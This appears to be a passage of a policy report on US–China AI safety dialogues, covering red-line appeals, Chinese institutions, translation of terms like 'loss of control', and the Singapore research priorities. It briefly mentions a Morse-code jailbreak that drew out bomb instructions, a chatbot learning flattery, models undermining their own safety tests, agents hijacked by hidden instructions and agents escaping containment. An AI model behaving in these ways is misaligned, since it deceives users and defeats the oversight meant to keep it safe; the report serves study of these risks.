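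The new emphasis has a drawback. If the main danger is a malicious user, the developer can help protect the public with the obvious remedies, identity checks and monitoring, whereas the danger of losing control of the system itself, if that is the main one, calls for limits on the developer's own work. A company can accept the London measures for closed models, some of which it may already use, much more easily than the Beijing rule against self-improvement.

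### Two wider appeals

Bengio and Hinton have also signed appeals supported by a much broader group than a few invited scientists. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began in September 2025 with about 200 prominent supporters, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists Nobel laureates, former heads of state, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry among the supporters. The supporters suggested bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*.

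These were examples, and the supporters left governments to choose the actual limits. This made the appeal easier to sign than the Beijing statement, which required scientists to agree on the wording of each rule. The appeal also attracted people from companies that had been missing from IDAIS. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba signed, and Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes several researchers at Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, and their employers made no promise. By early December 2026, with the deadline less than a month away, governments had not concluded the agreement.

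The Rome Declaration of July 2026 addressed both AI and nuclear disarmament. More than 200 people met for three days at the papal estate in Castel Gandolfo, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear experts and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The meeting followed an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The declaration ends with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest".

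The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. An automated system would never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and governments with nuclear weapons would review their forces for weaknesses that an AI system could exploit. The declaration does not say which uses of AI are reckless. This is difficult to judge when, for example, a person makes the final decision but relies on a warning from an AI system and has only minutes to check it.

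The Rome participants went further than the London scientists by calling for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development. They asked for less on self-improvement than the Beijing signatories, who had said that no system should improve itself without human approval and assistance. The Rome participants opposed fully automated self-improvement only where people could not monitor it and, if necessary, stop it. A company could therefore comply with the Rome version by monitoring the process and keeping the ability to shut it down, even if its staff no longer took part in the research.

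On 29 July, two weeks after the assembly, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that they "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow such work. Clarke calls the request vague, but the signatories could have described the tools they needed in more detail than the laureates could.

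## Chinese scientists and institutions in the dialogues

Western participants often want to know whom their Chinese counterparts speak for. Formally, they speak for themselves, and none can commit the Chinese government to anything. But most work at state universities or state-backed institutes, and several advise the government. These ties leave them less free than a Western professor to criticise official policy, but often give them a better chance of getting an idea to policymakers. Both the constraints and the access vary from person to person.

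### The scientists

Andrew Yao heads Tsinghua University's College of AI and founded an undergraduate class that supplies talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups. In 2024 President Xi sent him a public letter of praise. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, ranks him among the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He was speaking in China at an event the government supports, so his message was also for a Chinese audience.

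Ya-Qin Zhang comes from industry and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose members advise the state. He expects the most dangerous systems to arrive later than many of his foreign colleagues do. In a December 2025 lecture, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he estimated that truly autonomous and adaptable general intelligence was 15 to 20 years away. He worried more about an "internet of agents", in which AI systems interact with one another rather than with people and their failures can spread unpredictably. He also thought the threat of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from low to medium.

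Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has the most formal links to government of the three. He sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which tests Chinese models. In July 2023 he warned the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. His warnings go further than official policy but are consistent with it. According to MIRI, China's ambassador told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse".

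### Former officials and policy advisers

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is the leading figure at CISS, Tsinghua's security studies centre. She led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019, and at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 she urged countries to cooperate on catastrophic risks. In a newspaper article of February 2025, she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open-weight models might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness also helps outsiders find faults. Her argument is technically reasonable. It also suits China, whose companies publish many of the best open models, so it is unclear from the argument alone whether she is giving a personal opinion or defending an industry.

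Xue Lan runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. He and the ministry were therefore aware of the problem of controlling AI two years before scientists held the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. In 2024 he, Yao and Western researchers warned in *Science* of an "irreversible loss of human control". At the panel with Sanders, he called the existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI fragmented and less effective than they should be.

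### The organisations

**Tsinghua's CISS** is the main Chinese partner in security dialogues and also does research commissioned by ministries. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". In February 2026 the centre co-hosted a Track II workshop in Munich with Xue's institute, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and Concordia AI on preparing for crises that advanced AI might cause.

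**CICIR**, the think tank under the Ministry of State Security, sees AI mainly as a matter of national security. In a December 2024 essay, the office head of a CICIR research centre rejected developing AI first and governing it later. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the essay covered cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for weapons and social disruption, but also counted slower progress than other countries as a risk. If slower progress is a security risk, an agreement that held back Chinese developers could endanger security too. A second CICIR essay, in May 2026, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to effective rules.

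**Shanghai AI Laboratory** is a state-backed institute that trains and tests large models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, treats safety as an engineering problem and wants developers to test a model's abilities, safety and behaviour as an agent throughout its life. The laboratory's staff have first-hand knowledge of how such models behave internally, which few outside testers have. But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to companies' models. Those companies might also hesitate to give a model to a competitor.

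**Concordia AI**, a Beijing social enterprise founded by Brian Tse, researches AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. Tse told Sixth Tone in July 2026 that many experts feared misuse was developing faster than society's defences. Concordia AI also publishes safety scores for 47 Chinese and foreign models, in Chinese and English. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, OpenAI and Anthropic score higher than Chinese models. An organisation in Beijing can therefore publish unflattering results about Chinese companies, although ranking their products is safer than criticising the leadership.

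### The China AI Safety and Development Association

When Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, some Chinese experts wanted one too. In June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, several of them welcomed the idea in a discussion with the American physicist Max Tegmark. The next month the Communist Party's leaders set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to compete for the role, and websites appeared that were presented as representing the national institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese research network, but months passed without an official announcement.

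The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Xue introduced it and Yao gave the main speech. Its eight founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. Singer and colleagues argue that the government avoided having to choose between rival institutions by bringing them together. Another member, CCID, seems out of place because it is an industrial research centre that had done little on AI. It may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent economic development among the many people concerned with safety.

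Fu described the association as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues found large differences in mid-2025:

| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of existing institutions | New government body |
| Resources | No staff, research team or budget of its own that outsiders could identify | More than 100 staff and about £50 million a year |
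| Testing | None, though some members test models themselves | Tests frontier models for dangerous abilities |
| Main work | Representing China abroad and advising the government | Testing, research and international cooperation |

Fu wrote that the association had government support, but the Carnegie study could not establish which ministry had given it. The association cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Britain's institute also relies on developers' cooperation, but it has its own specialists to use the access they give.

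The association is more useful as a representative. Foreign institutes now have one Chinese body to approach, and Beijing, which usually prefers to discuss such matters at the United Nations, has accepted another channel. At its launch, the association circulated a proposal for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human existence. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Working with the association is harder for Americans because the US Commerce Department has put the Beijing Academy of AI on a list of organisations subject to export restrictions.

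Triolo, who attended the same conference in 2026, concluded that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In his account, Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute work out which risks to test for. No member of the network yet has the authority to act as an independent national tester.

### The Politburo and the standards bodies

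On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held only its second study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture and offered policy suggestions. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

Singer and colleagues think this language may reflect the influence of the association's leaders, but the evidence is thin. Zheng's university is not a founding member, and the government had already added AI to its national emergency plan that February. The association's leaders and the officials who wrote the plan may have been responding to the same developments.

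The association has a clearer link to the bodies that write technical standards. In March 2026 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set up a working group on AI safety with Zhou Bowen as chair. His deputies come from the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and other state bodies. At the first meeting Zhou called for the group to anticipate frontier risks, and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. Mutual recognition could give Chinese experts something practical to discuss with foreign testers.

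TC260's first priorities for 2026 included agents, safeguards and AI services that imitate people. It has also published a 90-page report on the dangers of autonomous agents, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. By September it had issued a third version of its general framework for AI safety.

CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry and another founding member of the association, tests AI models. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, an earlier CAICT report had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target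 large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July on another state-led benchmark, which addresses more familiar concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

Observers disagree about how far official thinking has changed. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as security and control of information, and Graylin found little interest among the companies in loss of control. Triolo thought the official view was beginning to widen, and described Xi's speech at the conference as groundbreaking. Both may be right, since a committee can list a risk well before a regulator requires companies to test for it.

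### What Chinese experts wanted from talks in 2026

Around the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026, several Chinese experts published essays on their hopes for official talks on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises these essays.

Xiao Qian thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She wanted the governments to work on narrow problems that endanger both countries, one at a time. She suggested technical exchanges on testing, joint or parallel exercises, shared definitions and a way to communicate about accidents. She feared that one government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Most of these proposals resemble what her centre and Brookings had done for years, so she had some reason to think they could work.

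Her colleague Sun Chenghao preferred to build on the one existing agreement, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun proposed that Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear powers join it, and that China and the United States add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. He did not expect either country to keep AI out of its nuclear command systems altogether, so he wanted them to agree on which uses to forbid. This would be much harder than repeating the principle, because each military would have to discuss how its command system works.

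Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set three conditions:

- **Reciprocity:** both countries should share incident reports and testing methods, and China would not let itself be "folded passively" into American rules.
- **Limited scope:** talks should deal with serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, and governments should not use AI security as a pretext to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
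- **Openness:** a few technological powers should not make the rules without developing countries.

The second condition concerns the main dispute between the two governments, since Washington defends its controls on chips and computing as security measures. The third could slow everything down if the two countries had to consult many others before agreeing on, for example, the format of an incident report.

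Xiao and Cai both wanted the governments to have a way to communicate about AI incidents. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the White House announced a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue after the September summit. In Shanghai that July, the request Graylin and colleagues heard most often from Chinese business and policy contacts was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export control lists, which none of the three experts made central to their essays.

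### How independent each side is

Chinese participants work within clear limits. Academics at state institutions generally need permission to travel, and their university presidents are usually party officials who keep research in line with national goals. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the party's aims for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering", so a Chinese professor who publicly supported a slowdown would be contradicting the government.

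Chinese AI safety researchers have few places to work outside the state system. The 2026 edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 the previous June, and identified 28 important research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write about one paper in ten. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which reports these figures, also explains why foreign donors cannot easily fund independent work. A foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and the money for a temporary project must go through the partner's bank account.

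Chinese participants express different views despite the limits. Zhang expects general intelligence to arrive much later than many people who fear it do, while Yao and Zeng speak openly of extinction. In 2024, Chinese scientists signed the Beijing statement against AI systems that improve themselves without human approval, well before Xi spoke publicly about preventing loss of control. They seem to have the most freedom on questions the party has not yet settled.

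Closeness to the state also has advantages. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. Xue can raise a subject with the State Council, and Zhou can do the same with the committee that drafts standards. Few Western scientists in the dialogues hold comparable positions.

Western participants also have obligations. Some work for AI companies, and others depend on a small number of donors, who may care more about some risks than others. They can criticise their governments freely, but officials need not listen. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden official says the Trump administration dismissed AI safety entirely when it took office. Americans who had built their contacts under the previous president lost much of their audience. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*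 (2026) points out that the leadership of American agencies changes substantially every four years, which makes it hard to follow up even on agreements between presidents.

Access does not guarantee Beijing's interest either. The same former official recalled that China at first gave American proposals for government talks on AI "a cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. Fu's centre had already been discussing AI and security with Americans since 2019.

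## Terminology and translation in AI safety talks

Chinese and American experts can argue for a long time before noticing that they mean different things by the same word. When the retired general Jack Shanahan joined the dialogue that later met in Thailand, its participants were still "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons. He told DefenseScoop that an American might say "system" where the Chinese word was translated as "platform". The two groups understood how much their ideas differed only after both had published their definitions.

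### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, as well as state security. A translator who uses *anquan* for both words will give Britain's AI Security Institute the same name it had when it was the AI Safety Institute.

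Anyone translating into English has to choose between "safety" and "security". A Chinese national standard for generative AI, which took effect in November 2025, uses "security requirements" in its own English title. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Its translators reasoned that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

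The appendix lists 31 *anquan* risks, a range that English readers would not expect from either "safety" or "security". The list opens with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. It also includes pornography, discrimination, the disclosure of trade secrets and unreliable answers, but not loss of control. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers sampled must be free of all 31 risks. A Chinese engineer who reports that a model has passed its *anquan* tests may mean mainly that it avoids forbidden content, while a foreign colleague may take this to mean that the model will not help to build a weapon.

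TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which has an official English text, lists many kinds of risk together, including errors by self-driving cars, theft of a model's parameters, threats to "ideological security" and, in the future, AI systems that try to seize control from humans. It also lists other countries' export restrictions, because these can cut off supplies of chips and software. An American who proposes talks on "AI safety" may therefore put US chip policy on the agenda without meaning to.

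The second version of the framework appeared in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it covered weapons and loss of control much more than the first, while the party's concern with political content was unchanged. China Daily reported commentary by Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who described the framework's aims as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

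China Media Project warns foreigners not to mistake this for agreement. Its researcher asked a Zhipu AI chatbot about democratisation in Taiwan, and it answered that there was no such process. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines. Under the sample test questions that accompany the Chinese standard, the chatbot's answer was safe. The warning is fair, but the interest in loss of control may also be real, because a category as broad as *anquan* can include new dangers without dropping the old ones. Participants can avoid much of the confusion by naming the danger they mean, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

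### Two glossaries side by side

According to Brookings (2025), participants in its dialogue with Tsinghua noticed early on that the lack of shared definitions kept them from understanding each other precisely. In Munich in February 2024, they began with six terms: weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, unmanned systems, human-machine interaction, and the pair "autonomy and automation". They compared the definitions of each term that their own governments' agencies had published. They did not try to agree on a single definition, which Brookings called reaching for "the lowest common denominator". Comparing official definitions was sensible because private experts cannot change how either army uses a word, and a compromise might have matched neither army's usage.

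That August each team published its own list. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) draws on Pentagon dictionaries and directives where possible. The Americans stress that their definitions are unofficial and that government policy overrides them. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) draws on a Chinese military dictionary, national standards and academic work. Its 14 authors include two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

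China Daily called the result a "shared glossary", though the teams agreed more on which terms to include than on what those terms mean. Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese team, told the newspaper that the purpose was to understand "why we define things differently".

The American and Chinese entries on "meaningful human control" set different conditions. In the American version, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. The military must also have tested the weapon and trained the operators. The Chinese authors point out that the phrase is not an official military term. They take it to mean that a person confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. An officer who sends out a well-tested weapon to find and destroy tanks might meet the American conditions when launching it,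 but the Chinese version would also require confirmation before each strike.

One country's official definitions can also contradict each other. The American entry on unmanned systems excludes missiles, but according to a footnote, the Pentagon's dictionary defines a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle.

In February 2025, again in Munich, the teams discussed terms for AI risk. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that they proposed 20 terms and that each team defined nine of them. The Americans defined an existential risk as one that could permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Many AI researchers reserve the term for extinction or a similarly permanent collapse, so this definition could mislead even an American scientist.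 By June 2026 each team had published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

### Control, loss of control and alignment

The Chinese word for "controllable" is *kekong* (可控). In the Chinese glossary, controllability means that people can direct, supervise, suspend or shut down an AI system, and that a human remains responsible for it. The Americans define it as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" how a system makes decisions and what it produces. They cover the ability to switch the system off under a separate term, "governability". An American might therefore call today's models uncontrollable because nobody fully understands how they reach decisions, a Chinese colleague might reply that the operator can always shut them down, and both could be right by their own definitions.

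The Chinese term for "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控). Li Qiang, a military law specialist on the Chinese team, found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li proposes that an AI system is out of control if it does not operate according to the objectives humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Three weeks later, Brookings added one term to the American list, apparently "loss of control." The Brookings definition covers only cases where humans are "unable to direct or oversee" a system.

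The first half of Li's definition is much broader. A delivery robot that keeps going to the wrong address is not doing what its owner intended, even though the owner can easily stop it. If the two governments agreed to notify each other of every loss of control, a Chinese official using Li's definition might report many ordinary faults that an American would leave out.

Chinese official usage is broader still. The second TC260 framework refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from a model how to make them. English-speaking specialists would usually call this misuse. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that policymakers also have no shared understanding of what the English term "loss of control" means in practice, even though it appears in a California law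 and a European code of practice.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests that lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps plan its military operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the specific acts. By analogy, an army that builds a weapon and sends it on a mission has overall control, but may lack effective control when the weapon picks its own target. This distinction could help experts discuss responsibility, but it is less useful for safety, because a commander who never ordered an attack may still be able to stop it.

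"Alignment" is usually translated into Chinese as *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), literally "value alignment". In technical English, alignment can mean only that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. The Chinese term raises the question of whose values the system should have, which the Chinese standard for generative AI partly answers by treating violations of "socialist core values" as a risk. The American glossary is vaguer. Under its definition, trustworthy AI should align with "core values in society", but it does not specify which society. Scientists can still work together on the narrower problem of whether a model does what its developers intended.

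Even when both sides accept a slogan, they can mean different things by it. The IDAIS scientists called AI safety a global public good to argue that countries should share the cost of research. Dong, writing for Tsinghua CISS in 2025, explained that China uses the phrase to argue that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of AI risks.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

For the Pentagon, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count. China's best-known definition, from a paper it submitted to United Nations talks in 2022, covers only weapons that China considers "unacceptable". Tsinghua CISS lists five traits that such a weapon must have.

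Suppose a soldier launches a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and destroys any it finds. The soldier can call it back at any time. Under the American definition it is an autonomous weapon, but it has only one of the five Chinese traits:

| Trait of an "unacceptable" weapon | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| It can kill | Yes |
| No human can intervene during the whole mission | No, the soldier can intervene |
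| Nobody can stop it after activation | No, the soldier can call it back |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it attacks only radars |
| It learns by itself and develops in ways people cannot predict | No, its software does not change |

A Chinese diplomat and an American campaigner could therefore both support a ban on autonomous weapons while disagreeing about almost every weapon an army might buy. A ban on the Chinese category would constrain armed forces little, because few commanders would want a weapon they could neither aim nor stop, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

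In the same paper, China proposed regulating "acceptable" weapons, which must obey the law of war and allow people to intervene at any time. Some weapons fit neither category, such as a missile that chooses its targets carefully but cannot be stopped after launch. It is not "acceptable", but it lacks at least one of the five "unacceptable" traits. China also objected to general restrictions on autonomy, which it said might weaken countries' legitimate defences. The narrow definition of "unacceptable" weapons fits that position, so a better translation would not remove the disagreement.

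### The two versions of the London statement

In April 2026, the IDAIS scientists signed a statement on preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University presents the English version as the original and the Chinese as the official translation, so the English should prevail where they differ, although Chinese officials are likely to read the Chinese version.

| English original | Meaning of the Chinese translation | Importance |
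|---|---|---|
| States should "commit to prevention efforts" | States should commit to working together on prevention | Matters |
| Non-state actors include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Non-state actors are groups or individuals acting without government authorisation | Matters |
| Attackers "with minimal capacity" | Attackers with extremely limited resources | Matters for judging the forecast |
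| "Domestic capacity" to test models | Independent or self-reliant capacity | Minor |
| "Some damage is now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid | Probably loose translation |
| "Trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives | Almost certainly a slip |

A government could follow the English version of the first recommendation by protecting its own hospitals and power stations, while the Chinese version commits it to a joint effort. The sentence appears twice in each version with the same difference, so this is unlikely to be a typing error. The translator may have wanted to bring out the signatories' intention, since elsewhere in the English text they ask the United States and China to coordinate. But the difference between a domestic programme and an international commitment would matter a great deal to a ministry deciding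 whether to endorse the statement.

The definitions of non-state actor differ most over hackers for hire. A private company that breaks into foreign networks under a government contract is a non-governmental entity, so the English definition can include it. The Chinese definition excludes it because a government has authorised the work. In May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side described the purpose of the official talks as keeping powerful models from non-state actors. The two governments could agree on that aim and still dispute whether it covers each other's contractors.

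The wording about capacity affects the scientists' prediction that such attackers would gain some state-level abilities within a year. A skilled hacker with no money has extremely limited resources but more than "minimal capacity". If such a hacker shut down a power grid, the prediction would seem correct in the Chinese version but doubtful in the English one.

The figures for money and lives were probably mistranslated because Chinese groups large numbers differently. It has single words for ten thousand (*wan*) and a hundred million (*yi*), so a million is a hundred *wan* and a trillion is ten thousand *yi*. The translator wrote "thousands of *yi*" for trillions and "thousands of *wan*" for millions, which made the first figure ten times too small and the second ten times too large. Someone who wanted to soften or strengthen the warning would have changed both in the same direction.

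The translation of "likely" is also inconsistent. Early in the statement, the Chinese is stronger than the English. Near the end, the English describes significant damage in the coming year as "likely", but the Chinese says only that it may happen.

### What organisers have tried

Drafting in both languages at once is the most direct remedy. Someone who has not seen the English could also translate the Chinese draft back, a check that would have exposed the wrong figures in London. American and Chinese nuclear experts produced a joint bilingual glossary in 2008, and the Chinese team printed Li's entry on loss of control in Chinese and English so that readers could compare them. Working in both languages takes time, and participants in a hurry to publish may leave the second language until the end.

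Examples help because they are easier to translate than abstract nouns. The American glossary explains autonomy with an aircraft that can find its way through a complex environment, and automation with the subsystems that keep it stable. The Chinese glossary uses reconnaissance drones to show that a machine can be highly autonomous without deciding whom to kill. Borderline cases, such as a drone that hunts radars, are even more useful because they can reveal disagreements between experts who agree about reconnaissance drones.

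In scenario exercises, such as the one with Green-Land and Blue-Land, participants have to make decisions, so differences in what they mean by a term show up in what they do. Organisers can find out what each side means by "human control" by asking when an officer must approve a strike. They could use the same method for a proposal in Xiao and colleagues by Sun Chenghao of the Chinese team, who suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. Sun thinks unofficial dialogues could start to work out which systems to include.

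Shanahan's group moved on from definitions to shared guidelines for testing military AI. People can agree on a test procedure without agreeing on what a disputed word means. If Chinese and American engineers give a model the same replica of a company's network to attack and the same time limit, they can compare how far it gets without deciding whether they are testing safety or security. They still have to agree on what counts as failure, which is unlikely for questions about Taiwan. But they could share a procedure for testing cyberattacks and leave each country to run its own tests of political content.

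## Agreement among scientists on AI safety research priorities

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should study, though they did not agree on how dangerous AI is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann et al., 2025), which came out of the meeting, notes that some experts think loss of control is implausible while others expect it within several years. Both groups can still agree that researchers need better ways to assess how likely it is.

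### How the Singapore text came about

A planning committee of eight prepared a draft before the meeting. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The committee drew on an international scientific report that Bengio chairs and on research plans from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI institute, among others. All the participants received the draft, and the writers revised it several times in response to written comments and discussion in Singapore.

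Several choices made agreement easier. Contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the committee left out research on AI policy. Where researchers used a term in different ways, the writers stated how they would use it without claiming that their definition was better, so they avoided the long comparisons that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams made. The writers also tried to include the topics that participants suggested. The resulting list is broad, so a funder can use it to find topics worth studying but will get less help in deciding what to leave out. The organisers published no vote or list of objections, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the participants supported each item.

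Contributors included staff of the leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft), which were mostly absent from the IDAIS meetings. The Chinese contributors came from universities, state-backed institutes and Concordia AI, but none came from a Chinese AI company. People from government institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and France also contributed, but the list of contributors includes no one from the US federal government.

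### Assessing, building and controlling AI systems

The first part of the text is about assessing risk. Methods for measuring AI systems are still crude. A high score may show only that a model is good at taking tests, and a model that behaves well in a laboratory may not do so elsewhere. Tegmark and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers found only after the system was released.

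The second part covers building trustworthy systems and borrows three steps from engineering. Developers specify how a system should behave, design it to behave that way and verify that it does. They also have to check that the specification describes what people want. For example, a chatbot trained to win users' approval may learn to flatter them, which meets the specification but isn't what people want.

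The third part, control, begins once a system is in use. For example, a company might run a second program that reads a chatbot's answers and blocks dangerous ones. Researchers would also look for ways to track AI systems across the internet and help society adapt to them.

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials at Singapore's technology regulator call the Consensus a "living document" and hope that governments in South-East Asia will use it to coordinate research and regulation.

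### The 2026 edition

The Singapore AI Safety Institute published a second edition in July 2026, after a two-day meeting that May with participants from 13 countries. Chinese organisations had a larger role this time, supplying five of the 14 members of the steering committee: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. One of the three lead writers also works for Concordia AI. Staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI contributed, as did two people from the state institute CAICT. The five American companies contributed again, but the list of contributors still includes nobody from the US federal government.

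The main structural change in the new edition is a fourth part on "societal resilience", which had been a short section in the part on control. Resilience became a separate part because a growing number of incidents showed that developers could not prevent all harm. It includes repairing software faster and sharing reports of accidents. The new edition also prioritizes research on misuse, open-weight models and models that undermine their own safety tests. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs for its task and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

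A new note for policymakers sorts the research by the problems that ministries deal with:

| Policy area | Examples of research |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Harder tests of a model's hacking ability; faster repair of software flaws |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Measuring how much a model helps an attacker; screening DNA orders |
| Child safety | Filters that keep abuse images out of training data |
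| Mental health | Trials of a model's effects on users, with gradual release, as for a new drug |
| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Open-weight models | Retraining a model for harm before release, to see the worst it could do |
| Loss of control | Checking whether AI systems that supervise other AI systems are trustworthy |

None of the seven areas covers military AI or political content, so the contributors did not have to agree on two of the hardest subjects between the United States and China.

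A text that takes months to agree on can also fall behind events. The 2026 edition repeats the judgement that AI systems are not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. Two months later Bengio, a member of its steering committee, told the UN Security Council about agents that had escaped containment. The two statements are compatible, because the Consensus uses "loss of control" only when people have no clear way to regain it, but a minister who read only the Consensus might have been less worried than Bengio was.

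### Three of the research problems

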